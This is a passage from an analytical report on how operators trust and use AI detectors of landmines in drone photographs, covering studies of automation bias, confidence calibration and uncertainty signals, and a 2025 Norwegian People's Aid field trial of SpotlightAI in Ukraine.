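*r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

With the illustrative weights, trust settles at 48 per cent when the system is 70 per cent reliable, at 62 per cent when it is 80 per cent reliable, and at 78 per cent when it is 90 per cent reliable. A person who gives failures more weight than successes therefore ends up trusting the system less than its reliability justifies.

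For most of the 39 participants, failures affected trust more than successes did, and trust changed a lot at first, then settled. Guo and Yang tested their model by predicting each person's trust ratings from that person's first ten trials, one in every ten later ratings, and the data of the other 38 participants. The average prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

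The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang distinguish people whose trust followed the pattern above from "oscillators", whose trust kept rising and falling, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four participants reported almost no trust throughout. A survey organisation with a few such operators would gain little from showing them a better detector, and would have to look at what they do with the detector's marks.

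The model differs from survey work mainly in that people find out at once whether each report was right. Survey operators seldom do, so they can only judge the detector by comparing its marks with their own judgement. If an operator is right about 80 per cent of objects and the detector about 90 per cent, with independent errors, they agree on 74 per cent of objects (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). To this operator, the detector seems to be right 74 per cent of the time, and even a perfect detector would seem to be right only 80 per cent of the time. If the two tend to make the same errors, they agree more often and the detector seems more accurate.

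An operator's first days with a new detector may affect trust the most. An operator who starts on ground that the detector handles badly could form a low opinion of it that later successes change only slowly. One who starts on easy ground may keep trusting the detector after the survey moves to harder ground, such as tall grass.

### Errors on easy and hard pictures

Operators may lose more trust in a system when it gets an easy picture wrong than when it errs on one that anybody might misjudge. Madhavan and colleagues reported in 2006 that catching blatant mistakes lowers people's trust in a system and raises their confidence in themselves. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, an idea that Dzindolet and colleagues named the perfect automation schema in 2002. People expect a human colleague to make occasional mistakes, so a single one surprises them less.

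Losing more trust after an error on an easy picture than after one on a hard picture can also be reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks a new detector is equally likely to be good or poor. A good detector misclassifies 1 per cent of easy pictures and 30 per cent of hard ones, while a poor detector misclassifies 10 per cent and 40 per cent. The chance that the detector is good falls from 50 to 43 per cent after one error on a hard picture, but to 9 per cent after one error on an easy picture, because good detectors rarely make that kind of error.

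Operators can misjudge a detector by its performance on easy pictures, because a picture that is easy for a person may be hard for the software. The hyperspectral search of the Oklahoma field, for example, raised many false alarms on the surveyors' markers, which no operator would mistake for mines. An operator who judged the method by those errors alone would underrate it. An operator could also overrate a detector that does well on clean mines on bare soil, which are easy to check, but misses faded ones in the grass that the operator does not notice either.

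Dzindolet and colleagues found that people kept more of their trust in a detector when they had an explanation for its errors, which may be what happened in the Dalhousie experiment. But an explanation can also preserve unwarranted trust. Knowing that the detector confuses markers with mines helps an operator who can recognise a marker, but being told that it sometimes misses things in vegetation may only make a high miss rate easier to accept.

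### Advice that follows someone else's priorities

People can lose trust in a system that makes no errors by its own standard. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 University of Michigan students searched simulated buildings for threats in three missions of 40 sites each. At each site, a drone gave a threat level, and a software adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the robot took about 15 seconds. Students who went in without it lost health points if there was a threat, as there was at 23 of the 40 sites. After each site, the program revealed whether there had been a threat, and the students then rated their trust.

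The adviser changed between missions. In two of them, it kept a fixed balance between saving health and saving time. In the third, it estimated each student's balance from their choices and adopted it.

| | Fixed priorities | Fixed, but learned the student's | Adopted the student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Sites where the student took the advice | 28 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
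| Mission score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust and agreement were statistically significant, but the differences in mission score were not. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students usually had enough information to decide without the adviser. The students trusted it more when it recommended what they would have done anyway.

The same could happen when one detector serves both military engineers and humanitarian teams. Given the consequences assumed earlier for misses and false alarms, a mark with a 5 per cent chance of being a mine is worth checking for a survey team but not for an engineer under fire. A threshold suited to the survey team would give the engineer constant false alarms, while one suited to the engineer would leave suspicious objects unmarked for the survey team. Either mismatch would lead users to distrust the detector, even though its accuracy had not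 changed.

Bhat and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which trust could fall even when the adviser and the person shared the same priorities. If both are very cautious and 30 per cent of sites hold a threat, the adviser should recommend protection at every site, although it will turn out to be unnecessary at 70 per cent of them. The simulated person judged the advice by what happened at each site and came to see it as overcautious. Survey operators may judge a low detection threshold in the same way. If every mark with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous is worth checking, operators are right to check even the weakest of these marks, although up to 99 in 100 of those will turn out to be harmless.

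The students in this experiment saw a threat level and made no visual judgement, so the study cannot show how people respond to marks on a photograph. It is relevant to mined land because it involves a choice between speed and protection.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Psychologists call over-reliance on software automation bias. It can lead to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is a form of under-reliance in which people reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

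*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to check the answer.

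| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows give shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so the cadets adopted roughly 8 per cent of the wrong advice they received, and the public roughly 18 per cent. A statistical model that also allows for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI gives nearly the same figures.

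Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They say they included only rounds where the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions used AI, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds where the advice agreed with the first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who was right at first and received correct advice had nothing to change, yet would count as having rejected the advice, so true algorithm aversion was probably much rarer than 44 per cent.

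The difference in wrong answers between cadets and the public is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, knew more about AI and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing, while the public barely reacted to this difference. Military training may explain some of this, but the experiment did not test its effect.

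Identifying an aircraft from three known features is much easier than searching a field for an object of unknown type and position. The experiment left out errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues point out, so it tested nothing comparable to overlooking an unmarked mine. Few cadets are likely to have worked in ordnance disposal.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed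 at random, and they got no feedback on their answers.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People changed their answers more often when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who changed their answers when the robot disagreed had an average confidence of 49 out of 100 in their first answer, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. When the robot happened to agree, confidence rose by about 16 points among people who kept their answers, although the agreement carried no information. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Believing the robot was more able made it reasonable for them to change their answers, but they had no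 evidence for that belief.

Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. It tests memory more than vision, because participants could not look at the symbol again. The robots also explained the task aloud, and most then gave spoken arguments for their opinions. Yet a machine that gave its opinions only as text changed people's answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, so the result does not depend much on the arguments.

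The two studies' results differ partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted changes only where the robot disagreed. If accuracy in the aircraft study's easier rounds matched the practice scores, the cadets gave in to about 10 per cent of the wrong recommendations that contradicted them, and the public to about 35 per cent. The rest of the gap probably remains because participants in the aircraft study could compare the aircraft's features with the guide, whereas the symbols in Holbrook's study had vanished. An operator looking at a sharp photograph from 12 metres is in a position more like that of the aircraft study's participants, and one looking at a butterfly mine 7 pixels long is in a position more like that of Holbrook's. Operators may therefore defer to the detector most on the blurred or overgrown pictures where it is also least reliable.

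### Risk, stress and routine

People may rely more on software when the stakes are higher, although the evidence is thin. Pearson et al. (2016) describe a 2012 experiment in which 40 people relied more on automation when the risk was higher. They point out that the sample was small and that the human adviser may have given inconsistent recommendations. If the result holds for army engineers, they would rely on a detector most when a mistake would do the most harm and they have the least time to check.

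Stress can also lead operators to reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Long periods of good performance can make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The detector may seem consistently accurate to survey operators when it leaves photographs unmarked. In the illustrative survey, more than 99.9 per cent of unmarked photographs contain no mines, even though the detector missed a third of the photographs that do.

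### Serving deminers and military specialists

The experiments above tested students, members of the public, officer cadets and airport screeners, but no serving deminers. One web search found no controlled studies or interviews on how ordnance-disposal personnel trust or use AI, though it may have missed unpublished or classified work. Such research looks feasible because serving units have already tried detectors. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a trial lasting several weeks at the base of 33 Engineer Regiment, a British Army unit that specialises in ordnance disposal and search.

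In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers about their trust in hypothetical military AI systems, in an experiment published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. Each officer read nine randomly varied descriptions of a system and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. The officers reported more trust in systems that rarely misidentified targets, worked under human supervision and did not kill. Nearly 500 officer cadets who took the survey a month later trusted the systems more and tolerated more false positives, especially when the system contributed most to the mission.

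The survey measured attitudes and did not observe anyone using a real system. Its scenarios concerned a war with a major power, and the officers were a convenience sample. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems that operate without a responsible human. A mine detector set to avoid misses would have far lower precision, but it could still be the right tool because a false alarm leads to a check, not an attack.

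*Human-Machine Teaming*, an opinion piece published by NATO's ordnance-disposal centre (EOD COE), warns that too much trust may make operators complacent and too little may limit their effectiveness. It recommends transparent software and diagnostic feedback but offers no data. According to its disclaimer, the piece is the author's personal view, which does not necessarily reflect NATO policy, and AI tools helped to improve the text. The piece also argues that people must keep the final decision so that rare cases are not missed. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, is a reason to doubt that a human check is enough for this.

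## Ways of telling the operator how uncertain a detection is

An operator who sees only a box on a photograph has to judge it by eye or accept the detector's result. Developers therefore add signals meant to help operators decide when to look more closely, such as confidence scores, uncertainty estimates, prompts and explanations. These signals help only if they differ between the detector's correct and incorrect results.

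### Why a score is not a probability

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often its marks are right. To check this, a team groups the marks on labelled pictures by score and counts the correct ones in each group. The table shows an invented result for 500 marks.

| Average score | Marks | Real mines | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
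| 0.75 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 85% |

This detector is overconfident, because the share of real mines in every group is lower than the group's score. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between score and observed share weighted by the number of marks in each group, is 19 points. Marks with higher scores are still more often real, so the scores rank the marks correctly. A detector can rank well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse.

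Overconfidence comes partly from training. The network produces a raw number *z* for each box and converts it to a score, often with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that such scores look like probabilities but need not match observed frequencies. If a real mine has a raw number of 3, its score is 0.95 and it adds 0.05 to the loss that training minimises. Doubling the raw number to 6 reduces the added loss to 0.002. Training therefore keeps pushing raw numbers further from zero even after the network gets every training picture right, and the scores drift towards 0 and 1.

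Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence scores, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant that developers choose using labelled images. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) reports that this reduced calibration error from 3.5 to 1.9 points in a test on eye photographs. The model made the same 17 misses and 27 false alarms as before, because temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order.

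Calibration also depends on how common mines are. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct on a test field, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the mark is a mine. On land with a twentieth the density of mines and the same density of harmless clutter, the odds fall to 0.2 to 1, and a mark with the same score has a 17 per cent chance of being a mine. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new settings, reports that scores in those settings can be too high or too low, and that the error can vary with the type and size of object. If a survey team checks every mark scored above 0.01, scores that are too high lead to extra checks, and scores that are too low can cause the team to miss mines.

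### Poor pictures and unfamiliar ground

A middling score can have two causes that call for different responses. A butterfly mine photographed from 60 metres may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell it from a leaf. More training pictures would not remove this aleatoric, or data, uncertainty, so the team should fly lower or look at another photograph. A sharp photograph of an improvised mine may confuse the detector because its training pictures contained nothing similar. A person should judge that photograph, though suitable training pictures can reduce this epistemic, or model, uncertainty.

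Software cannot cleanly separate uncertainty caused by unfamiliar ground (model uncertainty) from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared several methods and found that their estimates of the two influence each other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also found that estimates of model uncertainty tended to rise with the image's actual ambiguity, with a correlation of up to 0.45. A high reading for unfamiliar ground may therefore partly reflect a blurred photograph.

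### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network does not depend on just a few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on to estimate model uncertainty, a method called Monte Carlo dropout that takes little computation.

The software runs the same picture through the network many times, with different units switched off in each pass. The average of the results is the answer, and their spread is the uncertainty. For *N* passes with results *y*ᵢ and average *ȳ*, the spread is usually the variance:

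(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Suppose two marks both average 0.5. The first scores 0.5 in every pass, so its variance is 0. The second scores 0.1 in half the passes and 0.9 in the others, so its variance is 0.16. The first pattern suggests an ambiguous picture, and the second suggests a network trained on too few such objects. If the team sends every mark with a variance above 0.05 to a person, only the second mark is sent, so the team needs a separate rule based on the average score to catch the first.

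One hundred full passes take a hundred times as long as one. For the survey of 5,000 photographs described earlier, YOLOv12-Small would need about 21 hours instead of 12 minutes, and RF-DETR-Large 16 days instead of four hours. If only the last layers use dropout, the software can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones, which takes little extra time. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, switch off whole blocks of layers instead of single units. On YOLO and RT-DETR detectors, this gave slightly better calibration than ordinary dropout.

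### A test on pictures of ordnance

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) were, as far as they know, the first to apply MC dropout to ordnance, in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*. They fine-tuned the later layers of a network to classify images as grenades, landmines, projectiles or rockets. They used a public simulated dataset, with 5,208 images for training, 496 for validation and 248 for testing. One dropout layer, just before the final layer, switched off a tenth of the units, and each test image went through the network 100 times.

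The network classified all the clean test pictures correctly, so there were no ordinary errors for the uncertainty signal to flag. Lekhak and colleagues then altered one picture of a grenade with two standard attacks. Both change each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network's answer worse, one in a single step and the other in many small steps. The altered pictures look the same as the original to a person. The researchers also tried five noisy pictures, and the last row of the table shows the one with the highest uncertainty.

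| Picture | Network's answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade, unaltered | Right | 0.222 |
| Single-step attack, three strengths | Wrong | 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 |
| Many-step attack, two strengths | Wrong | 2.454 and 5.614 |
| Noisy picture | Right | 0.839 |

Uncertainty rose with the strength of each attack, but no threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A threshold of 0.25 would send all five wrong answers to a person, along with the noisy picture that the network classified correctly. A threshold of 1 would let three wrong answers through. An unnecessary referral would do little harm in a survey, but there are too few pictures here to estimate how many there would be.

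The reported variances are also hard to interpret. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so Lekhak and colleagues presumably measured the variance of the model's raw outputs. Dropout makes large raw outputs vary more than small ones, so the high variances under the many-step attack may partly reflect larger outputs rather than more uncertainty about the answer.

The noisy pictures came from the training set, the only part of the collection with added noise, so the network had been trained on them. All the data were simulated, and each picture showed an object that someone had already located, so the test did not involve searching for objects or working on unfamiliar ground. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that testing on real data could help set thresholds for referral.

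### Which cases to refer

On familiar pictures, referring a small share of cases can catch most errors. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a classifier to sort small photographs into ten everyday classes, with 93 per cent accuracy. Gogulapati then used 1,000 more labelled pictures to find a threshold at which, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 5 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. On 10,000 test pictures, the best rule referred 15 per cent, and 2 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong, which implies that the referrals contained about three quarters of all errors.

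The guarantee assumes that future pictures resemble the labelled ones. It also limits the total error rate, whereas a survey team needs a limit on missed mines. Mines are so rare that a program that never marks anything would meet the limit on total errors.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, aimed to keep a detector from missing more than 20 per cent of the objects in road pictures. For each kind of weather, they used labelled pictures to find the highest score threshold that should meet this limit. In fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector then missed about 19 per cent of objects and raised 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per picture. With a single threshold for all four conditions, it missed 25 per cent in fog.

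Detection was much harder at night, when a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects. Keeping misses within the 20 per cent limit at night produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. An operator who spent 10 seconds on each mark would need 7 to 20 minutes to check one such picture, whereas analysts at Norwegian People's Aid took 3 to 4 minutes to search a photograph by eye.

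Taylor and colleagues are developing a rule based on λ, the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. The software keeps a mark if its calibrated probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is the same as the earlier rule *c*/(*c* + *m*), with λ as the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a check.

Results from medicine suggest that referral will be harder for small targets and rare types. *SpatialUQ* (2026) describes a signal that selected 4.3 per cent of a set of X-rays for referral. The program had been wrong on 59 per cent of those, but they contained only a tenth of all its errors. The paper advises against relying on the signal for small, localised targets such as nodules, and a mine in a drone photograph is also small and localised. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López and Shamout, 2026) found that referral could make results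 much worse in intensive-care data. The models often gave low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, especially for rare conditions. A detector may do the same with improvised mines, which may be scarce in its training pictures.

### Choosing the more confident answer

When an operator and a detector disagree, a team could take the answer of whichever is more confident. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, tested this with 100 online participants and analysed data from 80 of them. In each of 100 trials, participants drove two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which responded with less delay. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer.

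The "AI" was a program that was right in 70 per cent of trials and drew its confidence ratings from those of earlier participants. Nguyen and colleagues made a good version, which drew on people who tended to be more confident when they were right, and a poor version, which drew on people whose confidence had little to do with being right. They call this difference calibration, but they measured only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

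Taking the more confident answer was right 75.0 per cent of the time with the good AI and 70.5 per cent with the poor one. The experiment adjusted the difficulty to make each person right about 70 per cent of the time, so the good AI added about five points and the poor one almost nothing. The rule also did better than participants' own final decisions, scoring 64.3 per cent against 60.2 with the good AI, apparently in a comparison limited to trials where the two disagreed.

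Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a poorly calibrated AI hurts the team, but the evidence for harm is weaker than they claim. Their comparison between the rule and the better of the two partners has a *t* value of 1.15, which gives a *p* value of about 0.25, but they report it as below 0.001. Participants did change right answers to wrong ones more often with the poorly calibrated AI (25.6 per cent against 11.0). By the paper's definition, though, the percentages of harmful and helpful changes should add up to 100 for each AI, and they add up to about 54.

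The rule would need changing for mines, because it treats a missed mine and a false alarm as equally serious. If the detector is 90 per cent sure that an object is a stone and the operator is 60 per cent sure that it is a mine, the rule removes the mark. Yet either opinion alone implies at least a 10 per cent chance of a mine, far above the level at which a survey team should check.

Operators may learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right. The AI was right half the time. For some groups, higher scores meant that the AI was more likely to be right, but the scores were too high or too low. Over 50 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 87 per cent with overconfident scores and from 62 to 88 per cent with underconfident ones. For another group, high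 confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44 per cent of these participants failed to learn this. Participants found out after each trial whether they were right, which survey operators rarely do, so operators may not learn to correct the scores at all.

### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

Continuously displaying a system's reliability may not change what people do. In Okamura and Yamada's (2020) *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, online participants flew a simulated drone along a road to inspect it for potholes. At each checkpoint they chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent after a thunderstorm began. An on-screen indicator showed its current reliability throughout, and participants knew that people were right about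 75 per cent of the time on average.

In four of the five groups, the software also gave a prompt when someone chose the automatic inspection in the storm after doing so at one of the previous two checkpoints. The prompt was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| | No prompt | Written message |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected by eye, good weather | 15% | 17% |
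| Inspected by eye, storm | 22% | 63% |
| Correct inspections, storm | 60% | 72% |

Without a prompt, participants kept using the automatic inspection even though the indicator showed that it had become unreliable. The written message changed behaviour most. Sensitivity (*d*′) was significantly higher with the message (0.92) than without it (0.38). Correct inspections did not differ significantly across the five groups (*p* = 0.18). Of the 194 people who joined, 78 strayed off the route and did not finish, leaving 18 to 29 in each group.

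The storm barely affected people's own inspections, which were right about 86 per cent of the time, so switching to them was clearly better. In a minefield, though, mud or tall grass hides mines from operators too. The experimenters had also set the reliability of the automatic inspection, so they knew exactly when it had become worse than a person's. On a real survey, someone would have to measure the detector's recall under similar conditions before the software could prompt operators at the right time.

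### Explanations and highlighted regions

Some programs produce a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the score. One way to find these parts is to cover one small patch at a time and record how far the score falls. A heat map can reveal that a detector is responding to a surveyor's marker or a painted letter instead of the mine. But if the detector wrongly marks a round stone as a mine, the map will highlight the stone, which the operator was already looking at. The operator gets no heat map for a missed mine, because the detector has not marked it.

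Explanations may not improve decisions. Nguyen and colleagues cite work, including a 2021 paper by Bansal and others on the effect of AI explanations, to support the conclusion that a person and an AI together seldom do better than the better of the two alone. In the simulated drone mission by Holbrook and colleagues, spoken arguments had little effect on how often people changed their answers.

Explanations can also make operators agree with the AI more often without improving their judgement. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining alerts about attacks on drones, and tests for this using cases where the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong. If operators keep their answer in 15 of 20 such cases without an explanation but in only 10 of 20 with one, the explanation has made them over-rely on the AI, even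 if they also accept more correct advice.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar ground

All these signals may fail on new ground, where operators need them most, because detectors lose recall there and their estimated uncertainty may not rise enough to reflect it. Mardhani measured this on two collections of eye photographs by referring the most uncertain fifth of cases to a person.

| Trained on | Tested on | Missed before referral | Missed among the cases not referred |
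|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | First collection | 3 of 154 | 0 |
| Second collection | Second collection | 129 of 844 | 72 |
| First collection | Second collection | 616 of 844 | 519 |

In the last row, the fifth of cases that were referred contained 97 of the 616 misses, or 16 per cent. Referring a fifth at random would have caught about 20 per cent. A second measure of doubt left 478 misses, hardly better than chance. Mardhani tested only one model this way, so other models may transfer better.

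Monte Carlo dropout can fail in the same way. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a program for recognising coughs gave lower uncertainty estimates for its wrong answers than for its right ones, and keeping only the half with the lowest uncertainty reduced accuracy by 17.8 points. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) found on simple problems that the method sometimes gave lower uncertainty away from its training data than near it. More passes do not necessarily help. *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026) tried between 5 and 30, and the uncertainty estimates were useless each time.

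The network in the ordnance test could produce such errors because its only dropout layer comes just before the final layer. The earlier layers therefore produce the same output for a picture in every pass. If their output for a mud-covered mine is like their output for a stone, all 100 passes start from that stone-like output and will probably give the same answer.

The system can flag a whole place instead of single marks. In the action-recognition test, the network's highest score separated familiar from unfamiliar data well (0.943, where 0.5 is chance), but it could not show which answers on the unfamiliar data were wrong. The system can also measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found that using such a distance alongside the ordinary score kept the two kinds of doubt reasonably separate. On familiar pictures,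 distance is a worse guide to errors than ordinary confidence (0.82 against 0.92 in Gogulapati's version). A survey team could use distance to decide whether to trust the detector in a field and, if so, use the scores to sort its marks.

The team can also check the uncertainty signals on the new ground. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that, when heavy blur and noise ruined a program's output, its uncertainty still ranked errors better than chance but did little to improve referral. The paper recommends monitoring uncertainty on a small labelled sample, which a survey team could get by laying replica mines on safe ground nearby. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes recalibrating without labels, using an estimate of the program's accuracy on the new ground. This works only if the estimate is good, and a detector that is confidently wrong may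 look more accurate than it is.

Conventional detectors give no probability that unmarked ground is empty, so the operator cannot tell from them how likely it is that a mine was missed. The detector in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) gives this probability. It estimates how many objects to expect at each point of a picture and adds these numbers up over an area. If the total is Λ, the probability that the area is empty is e^(−Λ), so an area with 0.05 expected mines has a 95 per cent chance of holding none. On street scenes, the calibration error for areas of 1,000 pixels was 0.3 points, compared with 22 for a conventional program that labels each pixel. On drone photographs of Chinese cities, a version that also predicts the size of objects had errors of 8 to 23 points, depending on the size of the area.

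To be useful for a survey, such a map would have to be well calibrated and also give a lower chance of being empty to squares that hold mines, including mines unlike any in the training pictures. If one square in a thousand holds a mine, a program that gives every square a 99.9 per cent chance of being empty is perfectly calibrated, but it does not show the operator where to look. Riedlinger and colleagues did not test such a map on mines.

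## Results from use in Ukraine and in military trials

Norwegian People's Aid has published an unusually detailed account of detection software used on real minefields, including a six-week comparison of two survey teams. HALO Trust, another demining charity, the United Nations and the British Army have also tried such software but have released fewer figures. All four give more detail on finds, hours or hectares than on what operators did with the software's marks.

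### Survey with SpotlightAI

SpotlightAI searches colour photographs from ordinary commercial drones for ordnance on the surface. According to the product description *Drone-based AI Landmine and UXO Detection and Mapping*, the model was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled images of more than 150 types of ordnance, and it works on images in which each pixel covers less than 1 cm of ground. A Mavic 3E takes such images from heights below about 37 metres. At 1 cm per pixel, a PFM-1 butterfly mine covers at most 72 pixels. Baur and Nitsche's results suggest that an operator would notice an object of that size but often could not identify it.

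The survey team at Norwegian People's Aid uploads its drone photographs to the software, and an operator labels each mark the software makes as confirmed, suspect or removed. Every mark has coordinates, so the team can export it with its picture to the mapping program it uses to draw the hazardous area. Snow and bad weather stopped new flights in January and February 2025, so the teams ran a backlog of older surveys through the software.

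The operators' labels directly record how they used the software's advice. Kyaw Lin Htut reports 17,625 confirmed points but not how many marks the operators removed or left as suspect, or how many items they found that the software had missed. The removed marks would give the software's precision as the operators judged it, and the added items would give the minimum number of items it missed.

A stronger check would be to compare the confirmed points with what deminers later find on the same land. By the end of March 2026 the organisation had released nearly 24 km² of hazardous land in Ukraine and removed about 3,400 items from it, or 1.4 per hectare. The confirmed points come to about 3.4 per hectare of what the software counts as confirmed hazardous area. This gap does not prove that operators confirmed false alarms, because the two figures cover different land and an item photographed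 in two surveys may appear as two points.

### The trial of 2025

The trial ran from 1 August to 8 September 2025 in a region of Ukraine that Kyaw Lin Htut does not name for security reasons. Two teams of two people did their normal survey work. Team A analysed its drone images by eye and Team B used SpotlightAI. The organisation randomly assigned different villages to each team. All its other survey teams were using the software by then, so Team A may have been working without a tool it was used to.

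| Person-hours | Team A, without software | Team B, with software |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the drone | 13.5 | 27 |
| Analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Travel | 46.5 | 41 |
| Hazardous area reports | 40.5 | 35.5 |
| Desk study, planning, interviews and other survey work | 55 | 98.5 |
| Other activities | 123.5 | 78 |
| Total | 323.5 | 326 |

The teams spent nearly the same time on image analysis, but Team B flew for twice as long. Team B needed 1.7 person-hours of analysis for each person-hour of flying, and Team A needed 3.3. This is the best evidence in the trial that the software saves time, but it is uncertain because it assumes that the number of photographs grows with flying time, and Kyaw Lin Htut does not give that number. The time sheet also has a single line for image analysis, so it is unclear whether Team B's operators searched the rest of the pictures by eye after checking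 the marks or looked at the marks alone. Looking only at the marks is faster but leaves every unmarked mine unseen.

| Result | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Villages or sites | 11 | 4 |
| Assigned land | 109 ha | 80 ha |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Size of those areas together | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |
| Person-hours per area found | 161.75 | 163 |
| Hazardous area mapped per person-hour | 57.66 m² | 119.85 m² |
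| Items found in disposal callouts | 23 in 13 callouts | 31 in 4 callouts |

Kyaw Lin Htut concludes that the software did not make survey faster, since both teams needed about 162 person-hours for each area they found. Team B did map 2.08 times as much hazardous land per person-hour as Team A, but Team A spent much more time on "other activities". The ratio falls to 1.69 when both teams' hours on those activities are excluded.

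Team B also spent more time on each assigned hectare, about 3.1 person-hours compared with 1.8 for Team A, excluding other activities. Much of the difference was in desk study, planning and interviews. The extra work may have helped Team B find more, regardless of the software's effect. Finding more evidence may also have added to the work, because the team had more to describe and measure.

### The claim of 2.85 times greater accuracy

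Kyaw Lin Htut measures accuracy as the share of the assigned land that a team mapped as confirmed hazardous area. Team B scored 4.88 per cent, 2.85 times Team A's 1.71 per cent. The reasoning is that a team needs direct evidence to confirm an area, so a team that confirms more land has found more of it.

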